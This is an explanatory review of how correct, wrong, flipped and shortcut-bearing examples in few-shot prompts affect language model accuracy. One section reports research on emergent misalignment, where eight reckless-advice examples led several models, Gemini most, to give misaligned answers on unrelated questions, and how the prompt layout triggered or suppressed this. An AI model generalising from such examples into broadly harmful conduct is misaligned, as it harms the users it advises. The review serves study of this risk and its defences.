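# Few-shot example design: how right and wrong examples in a prompt shape what a language model does

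## Few-shot prompts and the kinds of wrong example

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on huge amounts of writing until the model predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during this process, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls them "frozen" after training. Whatever the model needs for a particular task must therefore come from the weights or from the prompt.

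A few-shot prompt puts some worked cases before the real request. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives a short one: "the sea-la mer, oysters-huitre, the window-la fenetre", and then "cheese-" followed by dots. The intended continuation is "fromage". The prompt never mentions translation or French, but the three pairs imply both. "Fromage" also fits better than "le fromage", because the French in the pairs has an article only where the English has one. Each worked case is an example (papers also say demonstration or exemplar), and the new input at the end is the question (papers also say query, target or test input). A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, only an instruction such as "translate into French".

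These terms became standard with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) contrasted few-shot prompting with fine-tuning, the older practice of adjusting a model's weights on thousands of examples of one task. They typically allowed 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 text fragments GPT-3 could read at once. Later experiments often use four to 32 examples.

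Brown and colleagues used the term in-context learning for adapting to a task from the text of the prompt, with no change to the weights. "Learning" is a slightly awkward word because, as they noted in a footnote, the model may be learning a new task from the examples or only recognising one it saw in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, has the same reservation and notes that practitioners often use the term as if the model were learning something new. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes it more neutrally as the ability to infer an intended task from context. One of its examples is a model that writes a new file for a software project in the style of the existing files, without any question-and-answer pairs.

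In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) count any case where earlier text makes later text easier to predict as in-context learning, including following an instruction or playing a role. In their view, a few-shot prompt is a narrow case in which several pairs share one relation. Given "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci", the model has to infer the relation and apply it to "goodbye".

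A wrong answer among the examples should do little damage if the model uses them only to recognise a task it already knows, since the task remains recognisable. If the model instead learns the task from the examples, a wrong answer can mislead it about what the task is.

### Notation

Let D be the k examples in a prompt, (x1, y1), (x2, y2), ..., (xk, yk), where each x is an input and each y is the answer shown with it. The question x follows, and the model's answer is the y with the highest probability, P(y | D, x). For labelling tasks, researchers often compare only the permitted labels. In a zero-shot prompt, D is empty and the probability is P(y | x).

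Let g be the intended task, so that g(x) is the correct answer to x. An example is right when yi = g(xi) and wrong otherwise. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to separate correctness from usefulness. Anyone who knows the task can check whether an example is correct without looking at the rest of the prompt. Its usefulness depends on the other examples and on the questions that follow, so a right example can be a bad one to include.

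Examples of problems with several steps need a third element. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built prompts from triples of question, reasoning chain and answer, written here as (x, c, y). In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary pair would give only the answer, 11, while the triple first explains that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Papers also call the chain a chain of thought or a rationale. Its position before the answer matters because the model writes from left to right, so the finished steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain before answering, and does so without an example chain in the prompt.

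When an example contains both a right and a wrong version, c+ and y+ are the right chain and answer, and c− and y− are the wrong ones.

### A small invented prompt

Suppose a company wants to sort the messages that its customers send. A message is urgent when the customer cannot use the service at all, and everything else is routine. The following prompt is an invention, kept as short as possible:

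```
Label each customer message URGENT or ROUTINE.

"The app won't open since this morning" -> URGENT
"The app won't open the colour menu since this morning" -> URGENT (wrong)
[new message] ->
```

The line about the app is a right example. The line about the colour menu is a marked wrong example, which shows an incorrect answer and labels it as incorrect. A customer who cannot reach one menu can still use the rest of the app, so the correct label is ROUTINE. The writer does not define "urgent" in the prompt and relies on the examples to convey the company's definition, as writers of few-shot prompts often do.

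*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that examples can convey: which answer goes with which input, what sort of text the inputs are, what the possible answers are, and the format. In this prompt, the inputs are short complaints about an app, and the format is a message in quotation marks, an arrow and one word in capitals. Only the match between message and label depends on the examples being right, so a prompt whose labels were all wrong would still convey the other three.

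### Ways for an example to be wrong

An unmarked wrong answer is an incorrect answer that the prompt presents as correct. For example, a prompt might label "The app won't open since this morning" as ROUTINE, with no comment. Careless labelling puts such examples into real prompts, and researchers also add them on purpose. Min and colleagues did this by drawing each label at random from the permitted set. With two labels, about half of the examples are still right by chance, so this is a milder treatment than making every one wrong.

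An example can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so a check of the final answer alone would miss the error. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote such examples by hand for *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid chain is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. In the invalid chain, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, with no source for the 6. Wang and colleagues kept the facts copied from the question but rewrote the later steps so that almost no valid reasoning remained.

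*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on Wang and colleagues' analysis to distinguish three faults in a chain of thought: bad logic, steps in an impossible order, and irrelevant material. It also separates faults in the numbers and names from faults in the words around them. One irrelevant chain, for a question about Leah's chocolates, is about how long Patricia's hair has to grow, yet still arrives at the correct answer, 39. Another uses different numbers and ends at 21, so an invalid chain does not always keep the right final answer.

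When a wrong answer is marked as wrong, the prompt no longer presents it as correct. A marked wrong answer can therefore appear without the correct answer to the same question, as in the colour-menu line. *LC-ICL* (2026) describes a method of this general type for information extraction, which means pulling specified facts out of sentences. One model makes predictions, another compares them with the correct answers and labels the errors, and a wrong prediction is then added to the prompt with its label, alongside the correct examples. How much a marked wrong answer conveys on its own depends on the task. If there are only two labels, "URGENT (wrong)" leaves ROUTINE as the only possibility, whereas "100 (wrong)" as the answer to a sum rules out only one number.

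A contrastive example closes that gap by showing one question with both a right answer and a marked wrong one. For the colour-menu message, it would give ROUTINE as correct and URGENT as wrong. Chia and colleagues use the full form (x, c+, y+, c−, y−), which includes an explanation with each answer. In their illustration, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The right explanation reaches 624 pages a year, and the wrong one contains the same calculations in a scrambled order and reaches 12.

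Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, use mistakes that look more like a person's. In one example, a box holds four bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. In the answer marked "Incorrect", the 400 calories in a bag are divided by four instead of multiplied, giving 100 calories for the box instead of 1,600. Alazraki and colleagues distinguish prompts that show only the wrong and right answers from prompts that also explain the error.

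A near miss is a wrong example that differs from a right one in one or a few details. The term describes how close the mistake is, so a near miss may be marked or unmarked, and it may stand alone or be part of a contrastive example. The cookie answer comes close to being a near miss, since its only error is one wrong operation. The colour-menu line is a near miss of the line above it, because the two messages differ by three words, but the invalid chain about Leah is not a near miss.

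The idea is older than language models. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, credit it to Winston, who in 1970 proposed teaching a program a concept such as "arch" with a labelled non-arch that differs from a real arch in only one way. That one difference must then be why the example is not an arch. This inference is less reliable when there are two or more differences. McLure and colleagues describe a pair in which the arch has a wedge on top and its supports stand apart, while the non-arch has a block on top and its supports touch. Their program treats every difference as important, so from this pair it wrongly inferred that all arches have a wedge on top.

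Papers use the term "negative example" in different senses. In Chia and colleagues' work, it means an incorrect reasoning chain. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), where the task is to recognise whether a piece of code implements a given algorithm, it means code that does not, correctly labelled as such, so the example contains no error. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) uses "negative samples" for cases on which the model is prone to error. It uses them to find better right examples, and only those right examples appear in the final prompt. Results about one kind of negative example don't directly apply to the others.

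### Evidence about a rule, and text to reuse

A model can use an example in a prompt as evidence about the rule behind the task, or it can reuse the example's answer.

Qiu and colleagues give the idea of evidence a mathematical form. Let h be a candidate rule. The probability of an answer is then approximately a weighted sum over all the candidates:

P(y | D, x) ≈ sum over h of P(y | x, h) × q(h | D)

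The weight q(h | D) is how strongly the examples in D support rule h. Two rules that fit the line about the app are "urgent means the customer cannot use the service at all" and "urgent means the message contains the words *won't open*". Suppose the right example alone gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4 (invented numbers). For a complaint that the colour menu won't open, only the rule about the phrase gives URGENT, so the probability of URGENT is 0.4. Adding the marked wrong example should push both that rule's weight and the probability of URGENT towards zero. This is an idealisation, since nobody supposes that a model keeps a tidy list of rules. In Qiu and colleagues' version, h also covers assumptions about what kind of input to expect and which features matter.

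A model can reuse an answer from an example without inferring a rule, because text repeats itself and an answer that followed one message is a plausible continuation after a similar one. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) named the strong form of this the copying effect, the tendency to reuse the answer attached to the example most similar to the question.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a puzzle that distinguishes following a rule from going by resemblance. In a version with colours and shapes, a prompt labels a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "wug", then asks for the label of a blue circle. Someone looking for the simplest rule notices that colour alone explains all three labels and answers "wug". Someone going by resemblance has no clear answer, because the blue circle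 shares its colour with a "wug" and its shape with a "dax". On many ordinary questions, both approaches give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one was used.

A shortcut is a rule that fits the examples shown but is not the intended rule and fails on other inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners and are smaller. Shape, position and the number of white pixels therefore each separate the two classes perfectly. People would say that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the pictures indicates this, and a rule based on position fails when a star appears in a moon's corner.

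That argument concerns networks that learn by changing their weights, but it also applies to prompts, where the examples are far fewer and so rule out far less. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish between shortcuts a model learns from the examples and preferences it already has from training, such as a leaning towards common words as answers. They add that these preferences may make it easier for the model to pick up shortcuts. Google Cloud's prompt-writing guide, *Include few-shot examples*, warns of "unintended patterns" and advises pairing examples with clear instructions.

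In the invented prompt, the phrase "won't open" is a shortcut. It explains the right example as well as the intended rule does, but it fails on "I can't log in on any of my devices", which is urgent and doesn't contain the phrase. The colour-menu line is meant to break the shortcut, but a model may instead use it as a reason to label an urgent message that resembles it ROUTINE.

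## Wrong examples that are not marked as wrong

In some experiments, wrong labels on the examples in a prompt barely lowered accuracy, and in others they lowered it from about 90% to below 25%. Much of the difference depends on whether the errors follow a pattern, and most of the rest depends on the model's size and how well it does the task without examples.

### Random labels on familiar tasks

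Min and colleagues tested six models in 2022, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets. The model assigns a label in 16 of these, for example whether a post is hateful, and picks one of several answers in the other 10. They scored every model with no examples, with 16 examples that had the right labels, and with 16 that had random labels. Because of limited resources, they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

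Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points on labelling tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice. On a smaller group of datasets, Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on labelling tasks but still did better than with no examples. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the gain from correctly labelled examples.

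The experiments changed one part of the examples at a time to find out what each part contributed. Replacing the inputs with random, unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. Prompts with only inputs or only labels scored close to or below a prompt with no examples. Random sentences paired at random with permitted labels show only the format and the set of labels, yet on labelling tasks they kept 95% of the gain from using examples in a small model that had extra training on few-shot prompts.

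Min and colleagues concluded that the model has already learned in training to link, say, a favourable review with the word "positive", and that the examples mainly help it identify the task. If so, correct labels should matter more when the model hasn't learned that link. The effect varied across datasets, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts.

### Invalid reasoning chains

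Problems with several steps seem like a harder test, because a model that imitated a faulty chain would reach a wrong answer. In 2022, Wang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the invalid chain about Leah's chocolates and others like it, and tested it on 800 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. In other prompts, they took valid chains and either put the numbers or words in an impossible order or replaced them with ones unrelated to the example's question.

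| Chain shown in the examples | GSM8K problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chain, only the answer | 15.4% |
| Valid chain | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8% |
| Words out of order | 25.8% |
| Both out of order | 23.1% |
| Unrelated numbers | 27.5% |
| Unrelated words | 32.8% |
| Both unrelated | 11.0% |

Examples with valid reasoning chains added 33.1 points over examples with only answers, and invalid chains added 24.1, nearly three quarters as much. When the model answered correctly after seeing invalid chains, its own reasoning was almost always valid, so it had not picked up the faulty logic. The two prompts gave different results on 196 problems, and on 62 of those only the invalid chains led to the right answer.

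The model did worse with example chains unrelated to their questions than with no chains. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its answers after unrelated chains and found irrelevant reasoning in 15, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. So the model copied how relevant and well ordered the examples' reasoning was, while its arithmetic and logic came from training. None of the changes had much effect on Google's Flan-PaLM, whose training had included worked chains for this kind of problem.

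Every invalid chain in that experiment still ended in the right answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, tested wrong answers and wrong steps separately and raised the number of examples to 40. In some prompts they kept the chain and changed the final answer, using a random number for maths problems. In others they kept the answer and corrupted the steps, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs. They used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. With four or five examples, neither change made much difference, which agrees with the 2022 results. With 40, either change cut accuracy by about half on GSM8K and on questions about dates.

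*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gives another reason for caution about the small losses in short prompts. It reports tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights, using four or eight reasoning examples with varying amounts of noise. In most settings the noise did little damage on GSM8K or on MATH, a second maths benchmark. The 72-billion model sometimes did slightly better with noisy examples than with clean ones. The paper's explanation is that strong models may ignore the examples and rely on what they can do without them. If so, correct examples would not help these models either, and we can learn little from the test about prompts for tasks where examples are needed.

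Errors in examples and errors in answers also seem to go together. In *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 write five examples for each question before answering it. They checked the examples behind 20 right and 20 wrong answers on GSM8K. All five examples were correct for 13 of the right answers but for only two of the wrong ones. At least three of the five had errors for six of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones.

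This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when the model can't solve a kind of problem, it will tend to produce both bad examples and a bad answer, whether or not the examples cause the failure. Li and colleagues also noticed that when flawed examples preceded a right answer, the flaws were often calculation slips, badly posed questions or mistakes in extracting the final number, and less often faults of logic. This seems to conflict with the experiment on Leah's chocolates, where faulty logic did modest harm. The most likely explanation is that a logical fault in an example the model wrote itself is a symptom of being unable to solve the problem, whereas Wang and colleagues put their faults in by hand.

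### Consistently flipped labels

Flipped labels give the model a consistent alternative rule, which random labels don't because they contradict one another. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in a prompt, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They used 16 examples per label and tested models from OpenAI and Google. They still scored the answers against the true labels, so on a task with two labels, accuracy far below 50% means that the model has adopted the reversed rule.

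Averaged over the tasks, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% with right labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. GPT-3 dropped only to about the level of guessing, and the accuracy of small models barely changed. The more capable model was easier to mislead because it was better at learning a rule from the prompt. Training on instructions reduced this effect. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below guessing even when every label was wrong.

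The same paper includes a test with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", which a model can learn to use only from the examples. Compared with normal labels, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot. On two of the tasks, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored above 80%, while smaller models in the same family did no better than chance. A wrong "Foo" label corrupts the only information available, so a model that tolerates wrong labels on film reviews can't be assumed to tolerate them in a prompt with private categories. The invented URGENT label falls between these cases because the word's ordinary meaning partly overlaps with the company's definition.

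Later experiments mostly confirm that flipped labels hurt performance, including in small models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tests models from the LLaMA and Falcon families. When these models did better than guessing with correct labels, they usually did significantly worse with flipped ones.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. When eight correctly labeled examples were replaced with eight flipped ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. A single flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, because accuracy fell to about the level of guessing and not well below it. The paper's main measure, the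 "semantic override rate", is zero throughout, but it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which no answer can do. The accuracies are therefore the only evidence. They show that eight flipped examples moved the model about halfway to the flipped labels, but not what more examples would do.

Other work from 2025 suggests that more examples can complete the flip. Yang and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion weights on a yes-or-no puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up, and it learned to give reversed answers as the number of reversed examples grew towards 40. The experiments in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) included models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, some with a different design from the usual transformer. When the researchers graded answers by the flipped labels, the examples improved every model's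 results on tasks that depend on understanding the text in the prompt. None of these label experiments includes a leading model of 2026.

In one of Krishna Kumar's results, examples helped even though all their labels were reversed. The task was to decide whether two questions on a website ask the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% with no examples, 71.6% with eight flipped examples and 78.4% with eight correctly labeled ones. Following the flipped labels would have lowered the score, so the gain must have come from something else in the examples, such as the format or the kind of input.

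### Why a pattern of errors does more harm

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared several kinds of error on the same 14 labelling datasets. With 40 examples, GPT-J lost 28 points when all labels were wrong in a consistent way, 15 when they were random, and 12 when half were right and half consistently wrong. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the wrong label that the consistent scheme assigned twice as often after 40 examples as at the start. It was following the wrong rule, since general confusion would have spread its errors over all the labels.

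The formula that treats examples as evidence about candidate rules explains much of this. Suppose there are only two rules, the ordinary one and its reverse, and that training has given them weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose also that under either rule one label in ten is a slip. (All three numbers are invented.) A flipped label is then nine times as likely under the reversed rule as under the ordinary one, so each flipped example multiplies the odds of the reversed rule by nine, and each right example divides them by nine:

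odds of the reversed rule = (1/99) × 9^(flipped examples − right examples)

After two flipped examples, the odds of the reversed rule against the usual one are 81 to 99. After three they are 729 to 99, so the reversed rule is ahead. Sixteen random labels on a two-label task include about eight correct and eight flipped, which cancel out and leave the odds near 1 to 99. A familiar task creates a strong starting preference, so it takes more flipped examples to overcome it. If the labels are "Foo" and "Bar", the two rules start out equally likely, and the first example is enough to favor one.

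Real models respond to wrong labels sometimes less and sometimes more than this calculation predicts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still near guessing after eight flipped examples, while an ideal reasoner with these numbers would have switched to the flipped labels after three. GPT-J still lost 12 points on the prompts with half the labels wrong, where the evidence cancels out. Reusing answers from similar examples would explain at least part of GPT-J's loss, and Halawi and colleagues found a mechanism of that kind inside the model.

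A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. Halawi and colleagues worked out which label the model would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In the early layers, right and wrong examples led to about the same accuracy. At a certain depth the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy with wrong examples declined from there on. In GPT-J, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with consistently wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with right labels only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

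They traced part of the decline to attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads in the late layers pick up the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the question and make those labels more probable. In a toy dataset where the prompt labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", one such head used those three labels when the question was "beet". Removing five of these heads from GPT-J closed the gap between right and wrong examples by 38.9% on average, and performance fell only slightly when the labels were right. Removing five random heads did almost nothing. The researchers chose the five using only the toy dataset, so the same heads seem to copy labels on many tasks. Most of the gap remained, so these heads are only part of the cause.

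Halawi and colleagues saw the same split between layers in ten other models, including Llama 2 and three trained on instructions. All 11 models were small by current standards, with at most 20 billion weights.

Checking that examples are correct is also not enough, because Qiu and colleagues found in 2026 that entirely correct examples can make a model less accurate than it is with no examples.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misconduct

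Besides giving a wrong label or sum, an example can show bad conduct, such as reckless advice given in the tone of an ordinary reply. A model shown one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models they had fine-tuned on examples of such behaviour. Afonin and colleagues then produced it using only examples in a prompt.

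Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens and what triggers it. Each prompt contained eight examples of an assistant giving irresponsible advice, either about money or about extreme sports, followed by one of 64 broad questions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for good conduct. They repeated the test with ten separate sets of examples for each subject.

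Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of the questions after the examples about money and to 32.3% after those about sports. Some of the 64 questions were closely related to money or physical danger, so Liu and colleagues also reported results for the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. The rates for those were 28.6% and 31.4%. People who rated 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found nearly the same proportions.

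The bad advice led to frequent misaligned answers only when the prompt also cued the model to continue it. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives that cue because it ends where the next answer should begin. When the same sentences appeared in the prompt as documents to consult, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%. In a test with the money examples, keeping the original question-and-answer layout but adding a heading that called the pairs negative examples produced no misaligned answers out of 128. Telling the model to continue the style and attitude of the documents raised the rate to 68%, while the same instruction produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained responsible advice.

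Eight reckless replies about money fit the rule "be reckless about money" and also the rule "be reckless". Gemini's answers to unrelated questions suggest that it gave considerable weight to the second. Liu and colleagues more cautiously point out that general instruction-following would produce the same pattern. More examples did not make matters worse, whereas they did with the labelling errors that Yang and colleagues studied. In a trial with a single set of examples, the rate was about 40% with two to eight examples about money and below 10% with 64, as refusals became more common. With only one set, the researchers could not tell whether the number of examples or their content caused the decline.

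Other models were affected much less. In the same kind of test with the money examples, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave almost none, although false statements presented as answers raised Kimi's rate to 6.2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but Liu and colleagues tested these three on only 32 answers per condition, so the true rates could be as high as about 10%, close to Grok's. Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. For Gemini, the effect disappeared when a system message (a separate instruction that ranks above the user's text) told the model to treat the material as untrusted evidence. This worked even when the user's text explicitly asked the model to continue the bad pattern, a request that produced misaligned answers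 about half the time without the system message.

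## How correct examples teach shortcuts

A prompt with no errors in it can still teach the wrong rule, because a short list of correct examples always fits more than one. If the company in the invented prompt could only ever receive ten different messages, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label them URGENT or ROUTINE. Six correct examples would settle six of the labels and leave 2^4 = 16 labellings that agree with every example. Real customers can write any number of messages, so no prompt can narrow the labellings to one. Most of the remaining labellings are arbitrary, and no sensible reader would consider them. The problem is the simple and plausible ones, such as "urgent means the message contains *won't open*".

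### How evidence shifts between rules

The formula that treats an answer as a weighted sum over candidate rules also implies a way to update the weights. Each new example multiplies a rule's weight by the probability that the rule gives to the example's label. Dividing by the total then makes the weights add up to 1 again:

new weight of h = old weight of h × P(yi | xi, h) ÷ (the same product, summed over all rules)

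Suppose the intended rule in the invented prompt has a weight of 0.6 and the shortcut has 0.4, and that under either rule, as before, one label in ten departs from it. The prompt then gains another example, "The login page won't open on any device", correctly labelled URGENT. Both rules give that label a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.36, and dividing by their total of 0.90 gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. Twenty more examples on which the rules agree would also leave the weights unchanged.

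The next example is the colour-menu message with its correct label, ROUTINE. The intended rule gives this label a probability of 0.9 and the shortcut gives it 0.1. Multiplying these by the rules' current probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.54 and 0.04, so the probability of the intended rule rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.93. Redundant examples could not have raised it, however many were added, because both rules predict their labels equally well. For the next complaint that some minor feature won't open, the probability of URGENT falls from 0.42 to about 0.16.

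The starting weights matter too. As with the flipped labels, a rule that training has strongly favoured takes several such examples to outweigh.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 prompts of 16 examples in which either of two rules explained every label. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. When tested on cases where the rules gave different answers, such as a favourable restaurant review, both models mostly went by sentiment. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 tended to go by surface features like shared words. Text-davinci-002, which had extra training on instructions,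 went by the task the dataset was built for.

Si and colleagues then replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that separated the two rules. When these examples favoured the less usual rule, the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed it rose from 30.5% to 51.6% on average. With the numbers above, eight separating examples would multiply the odds of that rule by 9^8, or about 43 million, so an ideal reasoner would have switched almost completely. The model may have fallen short partly because it can't easily work out some of the features. The share rose from 28.7% to 66.0% when the rule was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, but reached only 40.1% when the rule was sentence length. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the two kinds of text worked better than separating examples, and raised the share for the government-or-fiction rule to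 95.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether anything like this calculation happens inside a model. The idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which proves that a model would average over hidden concepts in this way if it had learned the distribution of its training text exactly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) objects that the proof depends on special assumptions about the training text and does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

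Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the theory. If the order of the examples carries no information, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner predicts a further example and adds it to its own prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, because the invented example contains no new evidence. The researchers found violations of this condition in language models and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

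*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model picks the single best-supported rule instead of averaging over rules. In the worked example, such a model would follow the intended rule from the start, at a weight of 0.6. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes inference as a procedure spread over the model's layers. Given these rival accounts of the mechanism, the arithmetic is best treated as a model of behaviour. It correctly predicts that examples that separate the rules should help more than redundant ones, but it is a poor guide to how much more.

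### Cues planted in the examples

The most direct way to test whether a model has learned a shortcut is to plant one. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a common word such as "movie", or the neutral sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with a particular label, leaving all the labels correct. They then put the same cue into questions with a different true label, so that a model relying on the cue would get them wrong. The main tests used four examples and two families of models, GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, with up to 13 billion weights.

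OPT-13B's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 96.0% by 20.6 points with the planted word and by 33.7 with the planted sentence. Tang and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the OPT models changed by less than 5 points when the cue appeared only in the examples, and by less than 4 when it appeared only in the questions. The link between cue and label therefore caused most of the loss. Writing style also worked as a cue, with examples in Shakespearean or biblical English leading to noticeable drops. Choosing the examples that scored best on ordinary questions gave no protection.

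In a prompt of eight examples, a cue in one example did more harm than a cue in four. The averaging formula can't easily explain this, since one example is weak evidence for a rule. The copying effect is a more likely cause, because only the single cued example shares the planted sentence with the question.

Tang and colleagues reported that larger models relied more on the cues, and their figures support this in most of the labelling tests. With the planted word, OPT-1.3B lost 5.8 points on film-review sentences and OPT-13B lost 20.6, which left the smaller model more accurate. But on product reviews with the planted sentence, OPT-13B lost the least of the four OPT models. When the task was to pick out a film director's name, the loss from a planted word shrank with model size, from 15.6 points to 6.6.

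### Hindsight Neglect

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar failure without any planted text, from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, each question describes a bet, its odds and its result, and asks whether the person was right to take it. The answer should depend on the bet's expected value, meaning the average gain if the person could repeat it many times. The prompt has ten examples, all answered correctly, but the good bets all happened to win and the bad bets all happened to lose, so the rule "it was right if it won" also fits them.

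The two rules then give different answers to the question. David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5 dollars, and he earns the 5 dollars. The expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70 dollars, so the decision was bad, but the shortcut gives "yes". People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answer every time.

Small models scored at the level of guessing. Accuracy fell below that level once training computation passed a certain amount, and the models from DeepMind and Anthropic kept getting worse as they grew. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could neither do the task nor pick up the pattern, while the larger ones could pick up the pattern. But Google's PaLM models got worse and then better as they grew, and GPT-4 did well.

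In Repetitive Algebra, another winning task, the prompt gives nine simple equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, then a question whose answer is again 39. Some model families, including GPT-3, did worse as they grew, which McKenzie and colleagues attribute to larger models' stronger bias towards the most recent answer. PaLM improved with size, and GPT-4 was almost perfect.

A larger model may be better at both finding the shortcut and doing the intended task. The sizes at which models follow the shortcut instead of doing the task seem to depend on how hard the task is, which would explain why studies of models in different size ranges disagree about the effect of size.

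### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Shortcuts like these can get into a prompt by accident. A support team's urgent messages may well be shorter than its routine ones, because people who can't log in tend to write less. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, studied the effect of linking length to label in five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, using seven datasets with two labels each. As examples, they used the longest inputs in the dataset for one label and the shortest for the other.

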